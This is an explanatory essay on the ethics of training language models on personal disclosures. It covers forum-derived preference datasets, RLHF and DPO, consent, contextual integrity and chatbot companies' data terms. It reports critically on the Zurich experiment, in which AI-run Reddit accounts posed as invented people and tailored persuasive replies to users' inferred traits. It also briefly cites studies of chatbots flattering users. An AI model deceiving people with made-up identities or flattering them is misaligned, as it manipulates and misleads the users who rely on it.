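# The ethics of training AI models on people's personal disclosures

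## How do personal disclosures become alignment training data?

A personal disclosure is something a person reveals about their own life, such as an illness, a relationship or a trauma. People have posted disclosures in online forums for decades, and many now type them into chatbots. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. AI companies and academic researchers train language models on some of this text. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the writers consented, whether models can leak private facts, and whether training on a disclosure can wrong someone who is never identified.

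Personal disclosures usually describe people other than the discloser, the person who wrote the text. A post about a marriage also describes the writer's spouse, a third party who may not know the post exists.

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web and some of it from forums. Given a plea for advice, a model at this stage may simply continue with more pleas for advice. Alignment, as used here, is the further training that gets the model to respond in ways people want. Disclosures can enter at either stage. Pretraining takes in forum posts as part of a broad collection of text, but someone building an alignment dataset often chooses a particular forum because of what people confide there.

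### One post, three uses

Suppose a woman posts this on an advice forum: "My husband found out in March that he has multiple sclerosis. He has stopped taking his medication and made me promise not to tell his family. I'm exhausted. Would I be wrong to call his sister?" At noon a stranger replies that it's her husband's illness and his decision. Three hours later another stranger writes that she can't carry this alone and should call his sister. By the end of the week the first reply has a score of 9 (upvotes minus downvotes) and the second has 212. Researchers have put real posts like this one to each of the uses below.

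The simplest use is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A researcher uses the woman's post as the prompt and the high-scoring reply as the target. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that reply, word by word, after a post like hers. She and the stranger who answered wrote the text, and the researcher used voters' scores to pick the reply. The research team now holds the text, as does anyone who downloads the dataset if the team publishes it. Later users of the model might also see pieces of the text, since models sometimes memorize training data.

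Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) turned personal disclosures into training data in *LLUMI*, a project to build a writing assistant for people who reply to posts about mental health. They collected over 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. They kept up to three of the highest-scoring comments for each post, which gave them 42,503 fine-tuning examples.

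The second use needs both replies. A researcher stores the post with the "call her" reply marked as chosen and the "his decision" reply marked as rejected. Records that show which of two or more answers people judged better are called preference data. Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the alternative.

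Preference data can train a reward model, which is a model that gives an answer a numerical score. The standard method comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, and it minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the post, *y*<sub>w</sub> the preferred reply, *y*<sub>l</sub> the other reply, and *D* the collection of such triples. The reward model has parameters θ, and *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the score it gives to reply *y* under post *x*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first reply is preferred, and 𝔼 is the average over *D*. If the reward model scores "call her" at 1.2 and "his decision" at 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is about 0.73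 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would adjust the parameters more strongly to match the voters' preference.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model they started with. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same pairwise loss to the language model itself. A reply's "score" is how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a frozen earlier copy.

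So the pair contains the words of the woman and both strangers, and one stranger's reply serves as an example of what not to write. As before, the research team and anyone who obtains the dataset can read them. The crowd again judges which reply is better. Kim and colleagues, who built 4,390 pairs for DPO mostly from vote scores, concede that upvotes may reflect popularity, writing style or what feels good to bystanders more than what helps the person in distress. The woman knows which reply helped her, but her opinion counts for at most one vote.

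For the third use, the researcher keeps the woman's post and discards the replies. The model writes two or three new answers, and an annotator, a person paid to read and rate such text, ranks them according to the developer's instructions. Three ranked answers yield three preference pairs. The annotator also reads about her husband's illness. Developers have a technical reason to prefer new answers to old forum replies, because according to Lambert, a model learns most from comparisons between answers written by itself or a closely related model.

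Kim and colleagues also took this step, though their raters saw an original Reddit comment and an answer from an OpenAI model as well. Crowdworkers rated 840 responses for qualities such as empathy and safety, and the team turned the ratings into 675 further pairs. The crowdworkers read a consent form with a warning about the emotionally sensitive content and a notice that they could stop at any time. To protect the people who had written the posts, the team removed identifying information and did not release the raw data, though these protections do not substitute for asking their permission.

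Increasingly, a model also supplies the judgement. Chandra and colleagues took 4,455 posts from mental-health subreddits, including forums on trauma and abuse, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 merge the comments under each post into a single preferred answer. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rejected answers, following a list of 11 kinds of bad support, such as emotional invalidation. Training on these pairs made small models recommend more of what the communities recommend. For one model, the share of matching advice rose from 0.30 to 0.48. The models also shifted towards practical fixes and away from comfort. This design needs no annotators to rank answers, but every post passes through a commercial model before becoming training data. Kim and colleagues did something similar for one component of their system, even though they recommend self-hosted models because cloud services can require sending disclosures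 to an outside company.

### Forum text

One of the early demonstrations of RLHF on language models largely used Reddit posts about relationship problems. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) wanted a harder summarization task than news articles, where copying the opening sentences already works well. They used Reddit posts that ended with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary by the poster. They filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping subreddits that a general reader could follow and dropping posts on topics such as suicide and graphic sex. In the resulting training set, r/relationships supplied 63,324 posts (54.25 percent) and r/relationship_advice another 7.45 percent.

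The team used the posts because they were plentiful, readable and came with free summaries written by the posters, not because it wanted to model relationships. It mentioned the skew toward relationship posts as a possible limit on how general its models were. In the fine-tuning stage, the team trained its models to reproduce the posters' own summaries. Labelers hired through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies then compared summaries, and OpenAI publicly released 64,832 of the comparisons.

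Researchers kept using the posts for years after that release. In the human evaluation for *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, volunteers compared summaries of forum posts, including a post by a woman embarrassed by her boyfriend's roomful of action figures. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), a paper on training reward models from fewer examples, still uses the summarization data and reprints a post by an 18-year-old high-school student about a girl he could not bring himself to ask to a film.

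Instead of paying people to make comparisons, as the summarization project did, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford used Reddit votes to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which they last updated in 2023. It holds 385,563 preferences from 18 subreddits. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the team inferred a preference only where a later comment had more votes than an earlier one, as the "call her" reply does in the invented thread. They looked for forums where answers had to rest on something more objective than personal experience, which excluded places like r/relationships. The dataset still includes disclosures, since r/AskDocs, where people describe symptoms, contributed 7,219 preferences and r/legaladvice contributed 23,287. Researchers still use the dataset. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), for example, uses it to test a method of steering a model's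 internal representations.

Posts about money, another private matter, also become alignment data. *LLMs Cannot (Yet) Match the Specificity and Simplicity of Online Finance Communities* (Kahl, Buz and colleagues, 2024) describes SocialFinanceQA, a dataset of 53,561 entries for fine-tuning and DPO drawn from 15 finance-related subreddits. The better answer had to outscore the worse by at least 10 points. Over 62 percent of the entries came from r/personalfinance, where the topics include debt and retirement.

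Training data on moral judgement comes from r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and commenters vote on who was in the wrong. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) gathered 32,766 of these stories, with 626,714 judgements, to train models that predict a community's verdict. Posters often edit a story after reading the comments, which could reveal the verdict to a model, so the team recovered the original text from a bot that preserves it. If a poster later removed a revealing detail, it would still be in the dataset. The Stanford team, by contrast, left edited posts out. In the portion of the *Scruples* data with reported frequencies, 54.4 percent of judgements blamed the other person in the story, so more than half of the verdicts a model learns to predict there are against someone who never gave their side.

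Researchers now use the same forum mostly to test models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses 2,000 posts whose top comment found the poster at fault to test whether chatbots flatter the poster anyway. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses 200 posts for a related purpose. Testing does not put the text into a model's parameters, but it keeps the stories in circulation.

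Newer training sets draw on a wider range of posts. *PrefPalette* (2025) uses 10,000 comment pairs from each of 680 subreddits, about 6.8 million in total. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) builds its preference data partly from Reddit confessions, requests for legal help and mental-health posts. It aims to teach models to rewrite text in ways that protect the writer's privacy, so people's disclosures are used to build a privacy tool.

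Some evidence suggests that general-purpose alignment does not need text this personal. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained separate preference models on 800,000 vote-based pairs each from Reddit, Quora and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The StackExchange model beat the Reddit model on each of five benchmark averages, scoring 76.7 to 59.5 on one of them. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well as the one trained on the full StackExchange data. The team therefore used only StackExchange for its main run of about 15 million pairs, and fed the result into Alibaba's internal RLHF pipeline.

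That comparison used one 7-billion-parameter base model, and its benchmarks give far more weight to catching errors and following instructions than to consoling people. The results of Chandra and colleagues suggest the opposite for a model meant to support people in distress, since general-purpose models matched the communities' advice much less often before training on it. The case for using intimate text looks strongest when the product itself deals with intimate matters, and weak when the posts were merely convenient, as with the summarization data.

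Access to forum text has also changed. The Stanford team scraped Reddit under its standard terms, with no written agreement. In mid-2023 Reddit restricted access to its data, and Kahl and colleagues had to end their collection at 2022. Reddit then licensed its content, announcing agreements with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI in May 2024. The licence fee goes to the platform. Free collection continued, and the 2026 sycophancy test used recent posts from another subreddit, gathered in March 2026 through Pushshift, a long-running Reddit archive. A licence settles only who may have the posts. Developers decide separately whether to use them in pretraining, preference data or live search results, and outsiders seldom see those decisions.

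### Chat logs

If the woman had typed her message into a chatbot, no strangers would have replied or voted. The record would hold her message, the model's answer and whatever she wrote next, which could run to pages because each answer can lead her to write another message. If she pressed a thumbs-down button, or picked one of two answers shown side by side, the judgement in the record would be her own. Lambert says both kinds of feedback are common, and that some companies train on them directly while others use them only to compare models. Any readers would be the company's staff and contractors.

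Developers describe such records in broad categories. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from third-party partners, synthetic data, and information that users or human trainers provide or generate. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, trains on chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use, and may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. Anthropic's *Model training notice* also lists answers that users send in as feedback and non-public datasets obtained from businesses. Meta uses public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's interactions with its AI features, and acknowledges that those interactions may include names and other details people provide. How much choice users have depends heavily on default settings.

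People can't learn from any of this whether a particular conversation or forum thread they wrote was used in training. The trade outlet PYMNTS found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a specific dataset or source in its California filing. Companies disclose even less about preference data. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. The forum datasets are easy to examine because academics publish them, but they may be a small part of what companies use.

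## Does posting in a public forum count as consent?

Researchers routinely copy Reddit posts without asking the writers, according to Adams (2024) in *'Scraping' Reddit posts for academic research?* They usually justify this by pointing out that anyone could already read the posts. Whether that justification is good depends partly on what consent requires and partly on whether this kind of reuse needs consent at all.

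### What consent requires

The most detailed account of consent comes from research on human subjects. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* traces it to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials over Nazi experiments on prisoners, and to the 1978 US Belmont Report, which followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men untreated for syphilis. The Belmont Report requires that people have the relevant information, are able to understand it, and are not put under unjustified pressure. Researchers normally add a right to withdraw. These rules don't generally bind companies that train on forum text, but they are a reasonable test of whether someone has really agreed.

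The woman who asked strangers whether to tell her husband's sister about his multiple sclerosis gave informed consent only if she knew that someone might train a model on her post, and roughly who and why. A person who posted in 2015 could hardly have known this. Recent posters often find out late too. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, quotes a user who had just learned that a platform had partnered with an AI company, and who said everyone's posts had already been training data for two years.

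Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that users mostly cannot give informed consent to training. One of their reasons is that even experts on machine-learning privacy only partly understand what models memorize and how well privacy defences work.

A forum post comes closer to meeting the requirement that consent be voluntary. Nobody made the woman write it, although someone in a crisis may have nowhere else to turn and can't negotiate a website's terms.

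She can also delete the post, but that doesn't remove the copies. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, reports that the Pushshift archive at one point had a backlog of removal requests more than a year long. On r/AmItheAsshole, a bot immediately copies each new post into a comment so that people can still follow the discussion if the poster deletes it. The *Scruples* team used copies of this kind. Removing a text from a trained model is even harder.

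Posting in a forum is not informed consent as research ethics defines it. Defenders of reuse can accept this and still argue that posting in public is enough, because nobody has ever needed informed consent to read and learn from what other people publish.

### The case for relying on public posts

People who post in a public forum choose their audience. The woman could have asked a friend, but she chose to post where anyone with a browser could read it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* compared forum posts with letters to the editor, which scholars study without contacting the correspondents. The reader added that studying what people did in public is very different from experimenting on them. Some researchers have published the same view. Adams cites a team that analysed 83 posts by people with suicidal thoughts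 and stated that it needed no ethical approval because the posts were publicly available.

Reddit's users have also accepted its user agreement. The 2021 version that Adams quotes left copyright with the user but gave Reddit a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to reproduce the content for any purpose, including commercial ones, and to authorize others to do the same. Formally, then, every user has agreed to let companies with a licence from Reddit train on their posts.

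Pseudonyms strengthen the case further. Most Redditors use one, and many open a "throwaway" account for a single sensitive post. Like the strangers who answered the woman's post, the researcher who copies it doesn't know whose husband is ill.

Finally, asking everyone may be impossible. One public dataset of mental-health posts covers 826,961 users. When Reagle contacted Redditors for interviews, the site allowed one message every 40 seconds. At that rate, messaging every user in the dataset would take more than a year of continuous sending. About 7 percent of the people Reagle wrote to replied, and fewer than 2 percent of those with throwaway accounts did. Being contacted can also feel intrusive, and one early respondent wondered whether Reagle was stalking people's message histories. Strictly requiring each person's consent would in effect forbid large forum datasets, including those that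 researchers build to help people in distress.

In reply, critics can start with the user agreement, which carries the least moral weight of these points. *Data journalism and the ethics of publishing Twitter data* reports a survey in which 76 percent of users knew that accepting terms of service gave third parties access to some of their information, yet 80 percent expected anyone who used their information in a publication to ask first. Evidently, many people thought they were owed this even though they knew the terms. Adams also argues that deleting a post should count as withdrawing permission. Deletion doesn't end permission under the licence, so this is a claim about ethics, not contract. But a researcher who justified using a post solely because it was public loses that justification once the post is deleted.

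Posting online can also differ from being in a public place. Nicholas Proferes, who has surveyed Twitter users about research, told the University of Kentucky that someone in a park can see an observer and walk away, whereas Twitter is "a one-way mirror." Pseudonyms provide important protection by reducing the harm a poster risks, but hiding a person's name does not amount to getting their consent. That protection can also fail. Reagle located original posts behind 11 of 19 research reports whose authors claimed to have disguised their quotations.

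The impracticality argument is more serious, but strictly it is an argument for going ahead without consent, and research ethics already has conditions for doing that. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, lists her conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk should be no greater than people face in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Researchers should tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them remove their data. If the research takes place in a community, researchers also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would in a school.

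Training on disclosures meets some of these conditions better than others. A developer of a general-purpose assistant would struggle to show that it needs intimate posts, since Alibaba's researchers got better general preference models from StackExchange than from Reddit. A team building a tool for people in crisis has a stronger case for needing them. The number of posters doesn't excuse either developer from contacting the moderators, who can be reached with one message, or from posting a notice in the forum.

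### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it, whereas much of this dispute treats "public" as a property of a text. The theory describes a flow by five parameters: who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. Changing any one of them can change what people are entitled to expect.

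Suppose a man posts in a support forum for survivors of childhood abuse. He writes that an uncle abused him, that his younger sister doesn't know, and that his nightmares have come back. A research team later copies the thread into a preference dataset.

| Parameter | In the forum | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The man | The research team |
| Subject | The man, his uncle and his sister | The same three people |
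| Recipient | Other survivors, moderators and passing visitors | Developers, annotators, anyone who downloads the dataset, and possibly users of the model |
| Type of information | Abuse, symptoms and a family secret | The same, plus a record of which reply people preferred |
| Terms of transmission | In return for support, under the moderators' rules, and open to deletion | For building a model, perhaps a commercial one, with little chance of withdrawal |

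Strangers could always read the forum, but training changes who sends the information, who receives it and on what terms, so the team needs its own justification. It may have one if its model answers survivors well, since that arguably serves the purpose for which the man posted, while a customer-service bot does not. Brown and colleagues mention that Crisis Text Line, a helpline, admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train customer-service models. The breach is clearer there than it would be for a forum post because the messages were private, but the purpose changed in the same way.

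Researchers can also limit who receives the data. For *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025), a team trained models to imitate individual X users, using their public replies to politicians. The team acknowledged that these users had not explicitly consented, but argued that nobody can build a provably realistic simulation without real data. It published neither the dataset nor the models.

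Brown and colleagues build on Nissenbaum's theory, and their central claim is that publicly accessible text is not always intended for the public. Someone other than the person concerned may have put it online, as with leaked emails and doxing (publishing a person's private details to expose them). People sometimes make posts public by accident. Authors also edit and delete what they wrote, but a model trained on an earlier version can preserve it. A model can also make information findable in ways nobody planned. In one case, a developer had posted a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details, and researchers extracted them from a language model. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for full public use, with further training on private text only for the user's own local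 copy.

Limiting training to text intended for the public would exclude most support-forum posts. It would also be hard to do, since posts seldom state their intended audience, and Brown and colleagues agree that identifying such text is difficult. The GitHub case suggests that their rule is also too loose in places, because the developer wanted the public to see the phone number, but not in a chatbot's output.

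A more general objection is that contextual norms are vague and keep changing. It isn't obvious who decides the norm in a forum with millions of members. Redditors know that strangers reuse their stories. Reagle counted over 22,000 YouTube videos of people narrating or reacting to r/AmItheAsshole posts. If a stranger may read a post aloud to an audience, one can ask why a company may not train a model on it. If everyone comes to know that AI companies train on forums, posting there may start to imply acceptance, and the companies would have created the norm that excuses their own practice.

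Brown and colleagues concede that the boundaries are "inherently fuzzy and context dependent." But a rule with unclear edges can still have clear cases, and some forums have written rules about research. A new norm also doesn't apply to posts that people wrote before it existed. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) illustrates this with an imagined "consent assembly", a group of users and non-users who study a proposed use of data and decide on everyone's behalf. In the scenario, the assembly refuses to let companies train image generators on old uploads, because people could not have foreseen the technology when they agreed to the original terms. A later assembly could decide differently about pictures that people uploaded after learning about the technology. By the same reasoning, the objection from changed norms is somewhat stronger for recent forum posts, at least where the posters know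 about AI training.

### What posters say

In a survey of 268 Twitter users published in 2018, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes found that 62 percent did not know researchers sometimes used their tweets, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018). Penn State's *Your Tweets Are Somehow Worthy Of Scientific Study* reports that 43 percent thought researchers weren't allowed to use tweets without the writer's permission. Sixty-five percent thought researchers shouldn't do so, regardless of the rules.

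Opinions depended on the research topic and on whether researchers took one tweet or a user's whole history. Reagle also notes that most respondents to the same survey were somewhat comfortable with, or ambivalent about, tweets being used in research. Many people seem to have minded not being asked more than they minded the research.

Reagle's own study covers forums much more like those in alignment datasets. By August 2022, users had deleted about 48 percent of the sampled posts from that March on three advice forums (r/Advice, r/AmItheAsshole and r/relationship_advice), compared with 32 percent on a group of mental health and addiction forums and about 20 percent on technology forums. Most deletions on the advice forums came within the first day or week.

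Reagle's interviews with 30 people, most of whom had recently deleted a post, don't support reading deletion as a refusal of reuse. Ten had feared exposure or wanted the post off their profile, while nine had got their answer or resolved the problem. Eleven didn't know about the archives that keep deleted posts, and six did. Asked whether the copies worried them, 16 said no, four were mildly concerned and three moderately. They cared about whether anyone could tie a post to their other activity or to their identity. One interviewee, who wasn't very worried overall, still thought that people "should have the right to be forgotten."

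These interviews are some of the best evidence that posters tolerate reuse of their posts, but the people who answered a stranger's message may be more relaxed about it than those who ignored it. Reagle also asked them in 2021 about archives, not about AI training.

A newer survey does cover training, and its respondents were much less accepting. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI in 2025. Among the public, 90 percent opposed letting companies train on public data without explicit consent, and 4 percent were in favour. Among practitioners, 64 percent were opposed and 31 percent in favour. The respondents came largely from mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact figures may not carry over to the wider population. The question was also about copyright holders, so some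 people may have had novels or paintings in mind rather than personal posts.

None of these studies measured whether people who post disclosures would mind someone fine-tuning a model on their posts. Together, the studies suggest that most people want researchers and companies to ask permission, and that many forum users worry less if nobody can identify them.

### The r/schizophrenia study

A UK-based team studied what it is like to be diagnosed with schizophrenia by collecting posts from r/schizophrenia, which it analysed and anonymized. It published the results in June 2024 in *Current Psychology*, a Springer Nature journal, and reported that it had secured ethical approval.

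Members of the forum objected when they found out, and so did people on X. Retraction Watch reports that members complained that the paper discussed ethics even though nobody had sought their consent and readers might be able to identify them. The forum required moderators' approval for all research, but the team had never contacted them. A moderator who goes by Empty_Insight said that speaking up even semi-anonymously was "no small feat" for someone with schizophrenia who struggles with paranoia, which made the intrusion particularly violating.

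The team retracted the paper, citing complaints and discussions with other researchers and people with lived experience of the condition. The lead author, Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University, apologized for the distress. Springer Nature commended the retraction but said that standards for such data were too inconsistent for a universal policy and that the journal judges each paper separately.

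Commenters on the Retraction Watch article disagreed. One asked how people who express themselves in public came to think that others needed permission to perceive them. Another answered that the forum had asked in advance not to be studied without approval, so a study of it needs a stronger justification, though some studies could still have one. A third doubted that a group had any right to decide for anonymous individuals.

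That doubt is fair, and what the moderators did next only partly settles it. They polled the forum's users, kept the approval rule, and created a tag that members could display beside their usernames to opt out of research. Nobody used the tag, and the moderators later removed it. Most members may not have minded research, but some may have avoided the tag because everyone could see it and they feared attention. Members who trusted the moderators to screen researchers also had little need for it.

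The study did not train a model, but the reaction to it raises an uncomfortable problem for AI training. The team had ethical approval and had anonymized its data, but people still felt wronged because it had ignored the one procedure their community had set up.

### The Zurich experiment

People post opinions on r/ChangeMyView, a forum of nearly 4 million users, and invite others to persuade them otherwise. They award a "delta" to replies that they find persuasive. Between November 2024 and March 2025, anonymous researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling anyone on the forum.

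*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalized version also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the "community aligned" version, the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on forum members' older comments, selecting those that had earned deltas from members. In each case the system generated 16 candidate replies, a model judged them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner.

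The team discarded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478, fewer than half. Personalized replies earned deltas 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent, and the fine-tuned model's replies 9 percent, compared with a human baseline of 3 percent. Training on the community's most persuasive comments therefore didn't help in this experiment, although the comparison is imperfect because the other two versions used several models and the fine-tuned version used only one.

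The replies included invented life stories. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In the prompt for inferring users' personal details, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported.

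The team told the moderators about the study afterwards, and the moderators informed the forum in April 2025, in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also said that the team had replaced the arguments approved by its ethics commission with personalized and fine-tuned ones, without consulting the commission again.

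The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. It later emerged that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and given the team nonbinding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Fiesler, who had run the Twitter survey, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

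The moderators in this case objected to researchers manipulating and profiling members, not to AI research in general, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that forum members reject it. The fine-tuning on old comments drew little of the anger. The moderators contrasted the study with OpenAI's work, which had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was happy to provide data to researchers, especially those who approached it beforehand.

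It would be a mistake to assume that a trauma forum shares r/ChangeMyView's tolerance for research. People on r/ChangeMyView mostly write arguments that they want strangers to examine, and the moderators' goodwill towards researchers is part of that forum's norms.

### People who never posted

Everything so far concerns the person who wrote the post. Her husband had asked her to keep his illness secret. He didn't write the post, agree to any terms or choose a pseudonym, and he can't delete it.

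Brown and colleagues show that deleting a person's messages from a dataset can leave their private information in other people's messages. If Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie, removing all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's message about the divorce. In a research dataset of emails from the energy company Enron, they found an employee who had sent a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. People also use private "whisper networks" to warn each other about someone outside the group, and details of that person's life may then appear in hundreds of other people's conversations. Brown and colleagues conclude that everyone who shares a piece of sensitive information would have to consent jointly to its release.

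Requiring people to get consent from everyone they mention before posting would be intolerable. A man abused by his uncle shouldn't need the uncle's permission to ask for help, and support forums are valuable partly because people can describe those who hurt them. But his need for help justifies only his post and the replies to it. A company that copies the post has no such need, so his justification doesn't allow it to expose his sister's family history to new readers.

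Asking third parties for consent may also do harm. To ask the husband, a researcher would have to reveal that his wife had broken her promise. One of Reagle's interviewees deletes any post that passes 300 upvotes, for fear that the people in it will recognize the situation, look up the username and learn what the writer thinks of them. Busy threads are likely to be attractive as preference data because their replies get enough votes to compare.

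A consent assembly would give non-users a voice as a group, which is more than they have now, but it couldn't speak for this husband. That leaves the decision with whoever builds the dataset. They can remove just the details that identify him, or also remove the illness and the promise, which leaves little of the woman's question for a model to learn from.

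## Do people who confide in a chatbot consent to training on what they say?

If the woman had told a chatbot about her husband's multiple sclerosis, the company answering her might also have trained on her message. Two of the main arguments for reusing forum posts would then fail. The company couldn't say that she chose to address the public, because she typed into what looked like a private window. It also couldn't say that asking for her consent was impractical, because it had her account and could ask her on screen at any time.

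Chatbots also encourage people to disclose personal information. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that people can reveal as much to a chatbot as to another person, probably because they feel anonymous and don't expect to be judged. When a chatbot offers "disclosures" of its own, users may disclose something in return, and designers sometimes make chatbots do this, for instance to support people's mental health. Conversation also adds detail to what people disclose. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who reveals that they have HIV and also that they got it from injecting drugs.

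Unlike a friend, a chatbot company can use a secret to improve its product. In the United States, the company is also free of some of the duties that bind a doctor. Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, explained in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the health privacy law HIPAA covers only data held by certain parties, such as healthcare providers and insurers. Users may not have the company in mind when they confide in a chatbot. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from chat logs whether people think they are addressing the tool, the model or the firm behind it.

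### What people tell chatbots

Outsiders rarely see real chat logs. Mireshghallah and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's creators gave people free access to the models in return for permission to collect and share what they typed. The researchers took 5,000 English-language conversations, one per IP address, and had GPT-4 label the task and any sensitive topics. They used a commercial tool to search the text for identifying details such as names and email addresses.

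The tool found such details in over 70 percent of queries, although WildChat's makers had already tried to remove them. It found them in 48 percent of translation requests, where people paste in letters and documents, and in 16 percent of requests to edit code. Almost 15 percent of queries mentioned sensitive subjects that a search for names would miss, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Health came up in 4.1 percent of conversations. One user wrote about feeling lonely during their parents' divorce. Another, whose girlfriend had posted a video with a boy, asked "am i in the wrong".

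The 70 percent figure overstates how much people revealed about themselves, because it includes the names of organizations and fictional characters, and the tool sometimes mistook code for web addresses. The labels for sensitive topics are more reliable. The team checked 20 positive labels for each topic and found 87 percent correct on average. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted to keep certain requests off their own accounts. The logs come from an early period of chatbot use, so they are better evidence of the kinds of things people disclose than of how often they do it now.

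### What the developers' terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states the rule for ChatGPT, but a user who wants the details has to read several pages. For example, Anthropic lists its retention periods in *How long do you store my data?* and covers chats it has already used for training in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

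| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | Main page updated 13 March 2026; current help pages undated | Setting announced 28 August 2025; latest privacy policy changes effective 8 July 2026; help pages undated |
| Personal accounts | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats unless the user turns the setting off |
| Business accounts | Doesn't train on them unless the organization opts in | Doesn't train on them by default, but may use feedback |
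| Temporary or incognito chats | Doesn't train on them; may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Doesn't train on them |
| Retention | Erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or has security or legal reasons to keep them | Keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and 30 days otherwise; keeps flagged chats for up to two years |
| Thumbs up or down | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
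| Turning training off | Stops using new chats | Stops using new and stored chats in future training, but can't withdraw them from finished models or runs under way |

The thumbs buttons are easy to misunderstand. Suppose the woman has opted out, asks ChatGPT about her husband and gets a cold reply. She presses thumbs-down. The button appears to rate only that answer, but OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation, including his diagnosis and the promise she made him. OpenAI explains this on its help page, but many people who press the button have probably just been upset by an answer, and they are unlikely to have read that page first.

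The exemption for businesses creates what King and colleagues call a two-tiered system. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover its Pro and Max subscribers, so paying for a personal account doesn't put someone in the better tier. An employee discussing a spreadsheet on a company account is protected by default, while someone discussing a miscarriage on a personal account has to find that protection in the settings. Businesses presumably get it by default because they wouldn't buy the product otherwise.

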